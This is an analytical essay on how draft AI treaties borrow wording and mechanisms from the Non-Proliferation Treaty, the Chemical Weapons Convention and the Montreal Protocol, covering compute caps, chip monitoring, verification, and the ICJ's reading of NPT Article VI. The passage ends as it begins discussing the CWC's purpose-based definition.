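# Nuclear, chemical and ozone treaty language in draft AI treaties

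## Which older treaties have AI treaty drafters borrowed from, and in which drafts?

Since 2023, several researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would limit or stop the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. The drafts borrow phrases, institutions and procedures from treaties already in force, and most of the borrowed text comes from two of these, one on nuclear weapons and one on chemical weapons. The drafts take almost no wording from a third agreement, on gases that destroy the ozone layer, but its rules on trade and on tightening controls address problems that an AI treaty would also have.

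Lawyers call a rule that moves from one legal system to another a transplant, and the term also fits clauses borrowed from older treaties. Whether a clause written for uranium or nerve gas can work for AI depends largely on what it has to regulate, because an AI treaty deals partly with machines in buildings and partly with software.

### The three treaties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It allows the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) to keep their weapons but not to pass them on. All other members promise never to acquire any, and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In exchange, they get access to peaceful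 nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament, though none of the five has disarmed. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) count 191 parties and over 700 declared nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one of the AI drafts. They also note that the treaty is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but that India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea left and built them too.

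The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, in force since 1997, requires every member, without exception, to give up chemical weapons, declare what it has, and destroy it while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Because ordinary industry uses many of the same substances as weapons makers, the convention bans toxic chemicals according to their intended use. It also attaches three lists of chemicals, called schedules, each with its own rules on declaration, inspection and transfer. Companies tolerate the inspectors, and states still trade chemicals for peaceful purposes. The convention has 193 parties, by the count in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the AI treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Members have declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them, Scher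 and colleagues report. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The convention has not stopped all cheating. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later held its air force responsible for chemical attacks.

The Montreal Protocol (1987) lists ozone-depleting gases, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons, which were legal, profitable and used in most refrigerators. It requires members to cut production and consumption on a timetable. Developing countries got later deadlines and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the switch. The protocol restricts trade in the listed gases with non-members, and members can tighten the cuts on a gas already listed without a new round of ratification. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have phased out nearly all production of the ozone-depleting gases. They managed this partly because manufacturers found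 substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, and it isn't obvious what could substitute for a frontier AI model.

### What an AI treaty would have to control

A current AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called model weights. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. In training, a program processes enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer or have a task done, which anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can do.

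Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A treaty with a compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP bans any training that takes more than a trillion trillion operations. AI chips are processors that do this arithmetic in bulk. Drafters usually measure their capacity in "H100-equivalents", based on NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

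The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues links limits on training to controls on chips. Training above 10^22 FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. Any set of chips with more than sixteen H100-equivalents of capacity (a "covered chip cluster") must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. These limits reflect how long sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take to reach each training threshold. Running at 8-bit precision and half their top speed, they would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Smaller sets can stay in private hands because the owner would have to run them for years to break the ban.

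The draft mainly controls hardware, starting with chips. The May 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit where Scher works, explains that software is much harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. This narrow supply chain is a bit like the nuclear industry's. Algorithms have no similar supply chain, and better ones let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, so the draft also restricts research.

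### The drafts

The oldest of these drafts is the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which appeared online in 2023 as a "treaty blueprint". *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review that recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", cites it among earlier proposals.

In November 2023 Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, published a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". Its fourteen articles would require members to prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. It would enter into force after two ratifications. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, says the draft takes "some principles" from the NPT, the CWC and TAISC, but does not identify which clauses came from which source. A collaborator who posted the text to the Effective Altruism Forum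 under the same title asked for follow-up work to strengthen it and describe the compute limits in more detail.

Miotti's list of sources looks incomplete. His clause on settling disputes matches, almost word for word, the one in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. His title and the "Deeply concerned" that opens his preamble also follow that treaty's pattern. He may have taken the wording directly from the treaty or through TAISC. Either way, the 2017 treaty is an odd model for an agreement that needs the leading AI powers to join, because the nuclear powers rejected it and none has joined.

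The next draft accompanied the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in September 2025. Aaron Scher had already presented a version in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, where he called it work in progress. In the online version, titled "Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence", the drafters write that they are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law". The treaty would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The names of these three bodies come from the OPCW, while the voting rules follow the IAEA. Five of the fifteen council seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, the same five states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

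Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published their revision, the MIRI agreement, in November 2025. It has fifteen articles and sits within a report of over fifty pages. They disclose that language models helped with research and drafting, and that a human reviewed all of the final text. The governing structure changed most. The fifteen-seat council shrank to two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, and the agency became a "Coalition Technical Body" that works under them. A smaller change affects the ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Article I of the book draft says each party "shall not develop" it, while the MIRI agreement says "does not develop". Treaty lawyers generally read "shall" as creating a binding duty, so negotiators would have to choose between the two wordings.

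All three full drafts ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but the limits differ slightly because the drafts count operations differently. Miotti's draft counts 32-bit operations. The later drafts count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

The most recent version is a sixteen-page paper in the IASEAI conference proceedings, dated 15 July 2026. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat their 2025 statement that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

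### Where the MIRI agreement gets its clauses

Each article of the MIRI agreement has a note on precedent, which makes it much the easiest draft to trace. Many of the notes lead outside the three treaties, to American–Soviet arms control: START I, which cut long-range warheads, the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, and the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. The main precedents that the authors cite sort out like this:

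| Part of the MIRI agreement | NPT and IAEA | CWC | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble and Article I, purpose | Preamble and Article I | | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons |
| III, institutions | IAEA Board of Governors | Challenge inspections | INF and START treaties |
| IV, training limits | | | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, Washington Naval Treaty, START I |
| V, moving chips into declared sites | Monitored nuclear facilities | Declared production facilities | Washington Naval Treaty, START I, Montreal Protocol |
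| VI, chip production and trade | Articles I and III | Ban on transfers | INF Treaty, Cold War and current export controls |
| VII, how owners use chips | IAEA cameras and seals | | INF Treaty, START I missile data |
| VIII, limits on research | | | US secrecy and export law, 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research |
| X, intelligence and inspections | Confidentiality rules | Challenge inspections | ABM Treaty |
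| XI, disputes | | Articles IX, XII and XIV | |
| XIV, revision | Review conferences | Easier route for technical changes | Biological Weapons Convention, Outer Space Treaty |
| XV, withdrawal | North Korea's exit | Article XVI | Outer Space Treaty |

The table cites many treaties as precedents for restricting chips, but none for restricting research on algorithms. The research row instead lists the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, along with US rules on exports and patents and a voluntary agreement among biologists. These are examples of domestic law and professional self-restraint, mostly from one country, and they give little idea how some 190 states would agree on which ideas researchers may not pursue.

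The AI treaty drafts contain parallels to the Montreal Protocol on ozone but do not quote it, and it comes up only once. Scher and colleagues cite Congress's amendment of the Clean Air Act to implement the protocol as an example of a state restricting its own industry to keep a treaty commitment. Their ban on selling chips to countries outside the agreement resembles the protocol's trade restrictions, but the accompanying note cites the NPT, the CWC and export-control groups.

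The notes are useful pointers but somewhat imprecise citations. According to one, the new Executive Council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA, not the NPT. It has 35 members, while the council starts with two. The comparison made more sense for the fifteen-seat council in the book draft, and it seems to have been left in by accident when the draft was revised.

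### Words, adapted words and mechanisms

Some borrowings are nearly verbatim. Article XVI of the CWC begins, "This Convention shall be of unlimited duration." Article XV of the MIRI agreement begins with the same sentence, with one noun changed. Such copying is of little concern, since a sentence about duration means the same whatever the treaty controls.

Adapted wording takes more care, because the drafter keeps the structure of a sentence and changes its content. The NPT's preamble speaks of the devastation that would be "visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". Miotti's version refers to catastrophic consequences "visited upon all humankind by a disaster induced by advanced artificial intelligence". The new sentence keeps the rhythm and authority of the original, but the negotiators in 1968 knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city, while the disaster in Miotti's version is a forecast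 that governments still dispute.

Drafters can also borrow a treaty's mechanism without its wording. Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons may have reactors and fuel so long as the IAEA can verify peaceful use. Scher and colleagues base Article VII on the same arrangement, which they call "conceptually analogous": a country may keep running AI chips so long as inspectors can verify that they aren't being used for prohibited training. If verification fails, the chips must be turned off. The two provisions share almost no wording, so a text comparison would miss the link. It is still one of the most important borrowings in the draft, and it works only if inspectors can tell permitted from prohibited use by examining a chip, as IAEA inspectors can by measuring and sealing uranium.

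### Why drafters borrow, and what precedent proves

Drafters borrow from older treaties partly for practical reasons. Miotti complained in 2023 that few people had tried to write a concrete proposal for international AI governance, despite all the talk about it, and he offered his text as a template. Older treaties supply the parts of a template that a newcomer would otherwise get wrong. This matters more when drafters lack a background in international law, as those of the book draft admit they do. Familiar terms also help readers compare treaties. Scher and colleagues keep "national technical means", which covers satellites and other remote sensing, because past arms control agreements used it, even though they suspect that some governments have dropped the term.

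Drafters borrow from older treaties mainly to persuade sceptical officials. They can point out that states have already accepted foreign inspectors in commercial buildings and numerical caps on things they are good at. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the great powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

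In MIRI's full report, Scher and colleagues write that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". They rest their case that the agreement would work on separate arguments, many of them specific to AI. MIRI's summary is less cautious, saying that the international community "knows how to solve this kind of problem". The cautious version is better, though perhaps still a little generous. The test ban treaty did not enter into force until 1990, mainly because of disagreement over verification. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. These agreements show that rival powers can sign such treaties, but they are poor evidence that rivals will stay in them for the decades that MIRI thinks a halt might need.

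Copying alone should not count against a draft, because professional arms control negotiators do it too. Scher and colleagues note that the ABM Treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites reappears in similar words in the INF Treaty, the 1996 nuclear test ban and New START. But arms control negotiators can reuse a clause about counting missiles from orbit for that same purpose, while AI drafters are applying clauses to a new subject, so a clause's good record tells us less about how well it will work.

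Private authors wrote all of these drafts, and no government is publicly known to have tabled any of them as a negotiating text. States have signed a binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law. The newsletter piece *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reported that the signatories included the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The convention is meant to protect democratic values while encouraging innovation. It does not set a compute threshold or provide for inspections of data centres.

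MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its draft agreement immediately. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals, followed by secure hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on binding limits begin in the third stage, and the agreement takes effect in the fourth.

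## Which phrases come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and do they keep their meaning?

The AI treaty drafts use wording from more than half of the NPT's eleven articles. Miotti used most of this wording. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT's and copied its formula for review conferences, but otherwise they mostly wrote their own sentences and cited the NPT in their notes. The table shows the closest matches. The NPT wording comes from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

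| NPT clause | NPT wording | 2023 Miotti draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, danger | "visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war" | "visited upon all humankind by a disaster" | |
| Preamble, purpose | "safeguard the security of peoples" | "safeguard international peace and security" | |
| Preamble, checking | "facilitating the application of International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards" | | "facilitating the verification of artificial intelligence activities" |
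| I, helping others | "assist, encourage, or induce" | | VIII: "assist, encourage, or share" |
| III, verification | "verification of the fulfilment of its obligations" | VI: "verification of the fulfillment of its obligations" | |
| V, benefits | "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions" | VII: "potential benefits from safe and beneficial artificial intelligence systems" | |
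| VI, arms race | "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" | IX: "cessation of an artificial intelligence arms race" | |
| VII, further rules | "right of any group of States to conclude regional treaties" | XI: "right of any State or group of States to implement regulations" | |
| VIII, review | "purposes of the Preamble and the provisions of the Treaty" | X: "purposes of the Preamble and the provisions to the Treaty" | XIV: "purposes of the Preamble and the provisions of the Agreement" |

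The match on sharing benefits is odd because Article V of the NPT concerned peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. It promised other countries access to the benefits without discrimination, at the lowest possible price and with no charge for research, though no state ever obtained an explosion under it. Miotti is less specific, asking members only to collaborate in good faith on distributing the benefits of safe AI.

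### The preambles

A preamble creates no duties, but lawyers use it to work out what a treaty's duties are for, so small changes can matter. Miotti replaces the NPT's phrase "the security of peoples" with "international peace and security", which the UN Charter uses to describe the responsibilities of the Security Council, the body that can order sanctions or authorise force. The phrase suits his draft because Article II requires members to report suspected dangerous AI projects to the Council. But the United States and China both have vetoes there, so a report about an American or Chinese company might lead to no action.

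Scher and colleagues write that their preamble is "modeled after" the NPT's, and the structure is similar. Both preambles name a catastrophe, commit the parties to verification and mention benefits, but theirs leaves out two things that are in the NPT's.

The NPT affirms the principle that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties, and its Article IV calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right". In the MIRI agreement, the parties are only "seeking to preserve access" to the benefits of AI, and no article makes that access a right. A government that joined would get less than the non-nuclear states got in 1968. The omission has some merit, since Iran has long cited Article IV to defend its uranium enrichment.

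The NPT's preamble also recalls that states must refrain from the threat or use of force. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) repeats this paragraph almost unchanged. The MIRI agreement omits it, and adding it would be hard because Article XII allows members to attack AI facilities as a last resort. A diplomat who recognised the opening lines of the MIRI agreement's preamble might expect the rest of the agreement to resemble the NPT more than it does.

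### "Assist, encourage, or induce"

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids a nuclear-weapon state to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. It doesn't stop one nuclear-weapon state from helping another, and the United States has supplied Britain with submarine missiles for decades. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention widened the phrase, as did the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, by forbidding members to assist, encourage or induce "anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits.

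Article VIII of the MIRI agreement applies two of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three verbs to research. Parties must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, and the article lists funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing among the ways of doing so. Scher and colleagues made the list long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and they want each of the three governments to be responsible for stopping its part.

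The verbs cover much more ordinary conduct when they are applied to AI research. A government has to make some effort to encourage another to build a bomb, but a university might encourage research by inviting someone to give a lecture. Article IV of the NPT also protects scientific contact by giving members a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of information for peaceful uses. The MIRI agreement permits research on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but a division of its technical body sets the limits and can change them. A researcher would learn little about those limits from the past fifty years of practice under the NPT.

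The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to "assist" other states in acquiring nuclear weapons, but Article I of the MIRI agreement uses the verb for help with prevention. Each party "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures by other parties to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states. Scher and colleagues explain that refraining from helping would not be enough, because a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. Their wording is weaker than this explanation, because the "or" lets a party comply by merely not impeding, so "assists" adds no enforceable duty. The 2025 version on the If Anyone Builds It website has the same flaw, with "shall assist, or not impede".

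Even a duty not to interfere could be demanding. If one member bombed a data centre in a non-party state and the attack met the agreement's conditions, a member allied with that state would have to not interfere. The NPT imposes no such duty.

### Stricter rules and review conferences

Article VII of the NPT protects the right of states to sign regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of their territories altogether. Latin American states had agreed on such a treaty in 1967, and states in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia later did the same. These treaties can only add to the NPT's restrictions.

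Miotti starts his Article XI with the same words but uses them to protect national regulations based on something other than a compute threshold (reading the draft's "FLIP" as "FLOP"), such as benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities. This is sensible, since small models can be dangerous too, but a rule based on benchmarks could also be looser than the treaty. Suppose a government licenses a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap, because it scored low on a test of dangerous capabilities. The government could argue that "nothing in this Treaty affects" its right to regulate by benchmark. The next paragraph of Article XI has a proviso against interfering with the treaty's obligations, but the paragraph on other criteria has none. The argument would probably fail because it would defeat the purpose of the cap, but adding the word "stricter" would rule it out.

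Both drafts use the NPT's formula for review conferences almost unchanged. The NPT called for a conference in Geneva five years after it entered into force, and a majority of its parties can obtain further ones at five-year intervals. Miotti keeps Geneva but makes the conference annual. Scher and colleagues set the interval at three years and add that even this may be too long for AI.

These conferences would have a different role under the MIRI agreement. States without nuclear weapons use the NPT's conferences to press the nuclear powers to disarm, and the formula helps them because "the purposes of the Preamble" include ending the arms race. In 1995 they could also use their votes as leverage, since the treaty's future beyond its first 25 years depended on a majority vote. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process.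 The MIRI agreement would have no time limit from the start, its Executive Council would convene the conferences, and amendments would take effect as soon as the Council's two members agreed. Other states could complain that the agreement was failing to preserve their access to AI, which its preamble mentions, but they would have no vote to use as leverage.

### Two classes of state

The NPT's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states, 1 January 1967, had passed before the treaty opened for signature, so no other state can qualify. The treaty doesn't define a nuclear weapon, and in 1968 its negotiators could manage without a definition.

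Superintelligence doesn't exist, so there are no current owners to exempt, and drafters have to describe what they are banning. The MIRI agreement has twenty definitions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the NPT is meant to contain a threat that already exists, while their agreement is meant to prevent one from arising. They find a closer parallel in the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which states adopted in 1995, before armies had widely deployed such lasers. They also note that the protocol bans the use and transfer of these lasers but doesn't try to stop anyone from testing one or making one by accident. It is therefore a precedent for acting early, but not for banning development.

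The MIRI agreement still has two classes of state, because it gives special powers to the United States and China:

- Inspectors from both countries must be present at any training run above 10^22 FLOP and approve it in writing before it starts.
- The technical body must give both countries all the information it receives.
- American and Chinese officials may interview researchers in other countries and provide auditors for high-risk organisations.
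- Challenge inspections, which a party can request at a suspected site, need the consent of both, so each can block an inspection on its own territory.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that no agreement would work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules faster. They also allow for new members, which the NPT's definition does not.

The NPT is unequal mainly in who may have nuclear weapons. Five states keep theirs, and the Article III safeguards bind only the others. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would accept the same training limits and chip monitoring as everyone else, but they would have the privilege of running the system. On paper this is fairer than the NPT, though the veto on inspections makes it less so.

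The agreement would also allow a less obvious inequality of possession. Countries could keep using models trained before it took effect, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP on any further training of them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the 10^24 threshold by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of these, but the best closed models belong mostly to American companies, which would keep their lead. The date of entry into force would then partly determine who keeps an advantage, as the NPT's cutoff date of 1 January 1967 does for nuclear weapons.

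Miotti's treaty gives no state a special position. It would enter into force once any two states had ratified it, while the NPT required ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states. Miotti's treaty could therefore take effect without any country that trains large models.

### The 2017 treaty in Miotti's draft

Miotti's draft shares some of its longest matching passages with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which he doesn't credit. According to the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, 122 states negotiated and adopted that treaty.

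The first sentence of Miotti's preamble combines wording from the two nuclear treaties. It starts with the 2017 United Nations treaty's "Deeply concerned about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences that would", leaving out "humanitarian", then switches to the NPT's "visited upon all". Near the end of his draft, the clauses on ratification, accession and the UN Secretary-General's role as depositary all match the 2017 treaty, as does most of the withdrawal clause.

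The wording of Miotti's dispute clause goes back to the CWC by way of the 2017 treaty. Under Article XIV of the CWC, states in a dispute must consult to try to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means, which can include the International Court of Justice if both sides agree. The negotiators of the 2017 treaty kept much of this sentence but replaced the reference to the court with one to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists peaceful methods. Miotti's clause also cites Article 33, so he must have taken the wording from the 2017 treaty rather than directly from the CWC. He leaves out that treaty's next paragraph, which lets a meeting of its members help settle the dispute.

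None of this would trouble a negotiator much, because these are standard clauses. The omission concerning existing models is more serious. Article II of Miotti's draft prohibits the "possession and use" of AI systems above the cap, as well as their development. Companies that already own such systems would have to give them up, as under a disarmament treaty.

The 2017 treaty has a procedure for disarmament. A state that joins with nuclear weapons must declare them within 30 days, take them out of operation immediately and submit a plan for destroying them within 60 days, and an international authority then verifies their elimination. Miotti took the 2017 treaty's standard clauses but has nothing like this procedure, which his ban on possession needs more. (Destroying a model raises problems of its own, because a copy of its weights is just a file.)

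### The promise to negotiate in good faith

Article VI of the NPT commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which includes conventional forces.

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The request didn't mention disarmament talks. The court voted thirteen to one to answer and gave its advisory opinion on 8 July 1996, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The judges split seven to seven on the use of nuclear weapons, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court found such use generally unlawful, but couldn't reach a conclusion about an extreme case of self-defence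 in which a state's survival was at stake.

The court held unanimously that Article VI obliges states both to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and to "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations. An ordinary duty to negotiate is a duty of conduct, which a state can fulfil by making a genuine effort even if the talks fail. The court held that Article VI goes further and requires a precise result, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects.

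That is a bold reading of a clause that uses only the word "pursue". The court also moved the phrase "strict and effective international control". In Article VI, it describes the treaty on general and complete disarmament, but in the court's version it describes nuclear disarmament, so a nuclear power can't easily argue that it may wait until every country has given up its conventional weapons.

Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet from a disarmament campaign, says the court ruled that nuclear weapons are "generally illegal" and that their owners must bring negotiations to a conclusion. "Generally illegal" is too broad, because the court ruled only on the threat and use of nuclear weapons and left one case undecided. The factsheet describes the duty to negotiate accurately, but an advisory opinion isn't binding.

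The nuclear powers have never accepted that they are in breach of Article VI. Christopher Ford, a senior American non-proliferation official under George W. Bush, argued in 2007 that the article requires states to pursue negotiations but not to succeed in them. The nuclear powers also point to deep cuts, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Critics reply that the nuclear powers are modernising their remaining arsenals and holding no talks on abolishing them.

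The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to get a binding judgment. In 2014 it brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. In 2016 the court dismissed those three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case the judges divided eight to eight and the president again broke the tie. The court never ruled on whether anyone had broken Article VI.

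Other states pursued a new treaty, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces it to Article VI and to the court's finding that no universal ban on nuclear weapons existed. The General Assembly voted in 2016 to negotiate a ban, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. Its preamble copies the court's sentence on the duty to bring negotiations to a conclusion, so the 1996 reading of Article VI is now treaty text, though no nuclear power has joined that treaty. A scholarly chapter, *The Meaning of Article VI*, still describes the nature and exact scope of the obligation as "uncertain".

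### What an AI treaty would inherit

Miotti applies the Article VI promise to an "artificial intelligence arms race". He drops the disarmament goals and the words "at an early date", which were the only hint of a deadline. His word order, "pursue in good faith", is closer to the court's sentence and the 2017 treaty than to the NPT, but he omits "bring to a conclusion", so it is unclear whether members must reach an agreement or only try to.

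If the treaty entered into force like this, one government could argue that it had met its obligation by attending talks. Another could cite the 1996 opinion and demand an agreement, but it would have a weaker case than the non-nuclear states have under the NPT. The court's "precise result" was nuclear disarmament, which roughly means no warheads. It's much harder to say when an AI arms race has ended, particularly if companies keep competing below the compute threshold.

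The promise to negotiate is also no longer part of a bargain. Under the NPT, most members gave up nuclear weapons immediately, and the five nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate about theirs. Under Article II of Miotti's draft, every member gives up the largest AI systems immediately. The remaining talks might be about military AI below the cap or about countries outside the treaty, but the draft leaves this open, so judges would have to guess.

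The same kind of promise does more harm in Miotti's clauses on verification. Under Article V, members would negotiate in good faith on letting independent evaluators into their countries. Under Article VI, they would negotiate in good faith to create an agency for "verification of the fulfillment of its obligations". That phrase comes from Article III of the NPT, where members agree to accept safeguards and must follow a timetable. According to UNODA's text, the original members had to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days of the NPT's entry into force, and each agreement had to take effect within 18 months of the start of its talks.

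The NPT contains two kinds of promise to negotiate, one with deadlines and one without, and Miotti uses the second kind for inspection. The cap on training would apply 60 days after the second ratification, but inspections might never start. A new AI agency would probably take longer to set up than the NPT's safeguards did, since the IAEA already existed in 1968, but even a generous deadline would give other members something to enforce. The MIRI agreement avoids the problem by establishing its technical body in the text and giving members 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into declared sites.

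### The legal rule on identical wording

Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers begin with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and any annexes. Lawyers also consider later agreements between the parties, how the parties have applied the treaty, and other rules of international law that bind them. Under Article 32, they may consult the negotiating record to confirm a reading or to resolve one that is ambiguous or absurd. China has joined the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

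None of these rules automatically gives a phrase the meaning it had in an older treaty. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea dealt with this issue in the MOX Plant case of 2001. Ireland relied on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to try to stop Britain from opening a plant at Sellafield that would make reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Britain replied that the complaint fell largely under other agreements, including a treaty on pollution in the north-east Atlantic and the European treaties, which had their own dispute procedures.

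The tribunal rejected this objection in its order of 3 December 2001. It reasoned that even if the other treaties contained identical or similar duties, interpreting them might not give the same results, because treaties differ in context, purpose, later practice and negotiating history. It refused to suspend the plant's opening but told the two governments to consult each other and exchange information. The order shouldn't carry too much weight, because it was an early ruling about jurisdiction and didn't interpret any copied clause in detail, but its reasoning follows closely from Article 31.

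By this test, the 1996 opinion wouldn't settle the meaning of Miotti's Article IX. The subject is different, there is no disarmament goal, and AI treaty members would have no shared practice to examine. A government could still invoke the opinion if the negotiating record showed that delegates chose the NPT's words to get the NPT's meaning, or the court's, and judges could take that record into account. Article 31 also lets the parties give a term a special meaning if they can be shown to have intended it.

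The notes on precedent in the MIRI agreement record what Scher and colleagues had in mind, but private authors can't speak for the governments that might sign it. Negotiators would have to put the notes forward themselves, or write their own, before a court gave them much weight.

### Familiar language or fresh drafting

Drafters have good reasons to reuse NPT wording. The treaty's English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese texts are equally authentic, so translators already have agreed equivalents for its phrases. Foreign ministries also have decades of advice on file about what the wording commits them to. For procedural clauses, reuse has almost no drawbacks. For example, the review conference formula hasn't caused the arguments at review conferences, and a new sentence would be no clearer.

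Vague language can be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union would probably not have signed an NPT that set a date for their own disarmament, and Article VI let them sign while disagreeing with other members about what they had promised. Governments negotiating on AI may need the same kind of compromise, but vagueness would do more harm in an AI treaty. The NPT could work for decades without disarmament because its inspections didn't depend on Article VI, whereas Miotti's inspections would depend entirely on promises like it.

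Borrowing Article VI's wording could also bring the dispute over nuclear disarmament into the AI talks. If an AI treaty required its members to bring negotiations to a conclusion, the United States might worry that signing would endorse the International Court of Justice's 1996 reading of the NPT, which it has avoided doing for thirty years. If the treaty left those words out, non-nuclear states might object that the omission weakened that reading.

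New wording makes more sense for clauses that impose obligations on states. A replacement for Miotti's Article IX could name the agreement still to be negotiated, such as an inspection protocol, and set dates for the talks to start and end. It should also specify what happens if the talks fail, perhaps by lowering the compute threshold until members agree. Negotiators who wanted to keep "assist, encourage, or induce" could define each verb for research and state whether teaching a published method counts as any of them. The definitions would take longer to agree on than the old phrase, because governments would have to settle their disagreements before signing.

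## Can a treaty ban AI by purpose, as the chemical weapons treaty bans chemicals?

The NPT doesn't define a nuclear weapon, but the CWC defines a chemical weapon with some care. Under its general purpose criterion, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on what its owner intends to do with it. Miotti's draft, the 2025 book draft and the MIRI agreement all limit the amount of computation instead, even though the criterion seems an obvious one to borrow, since AI also has both peaceful and harmful uses.

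### How Article II works

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. Article II, as published by the OPCW, defines these as all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those "intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't rely on toxicity, such as rocket fuel. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, explains that the convention prohibits purposes rather than chemicals. A toxic chemical held for no particular purpose doesn't qualify for the exception, so a government can't lawfully keep nerve agent while it decides what to do with it.

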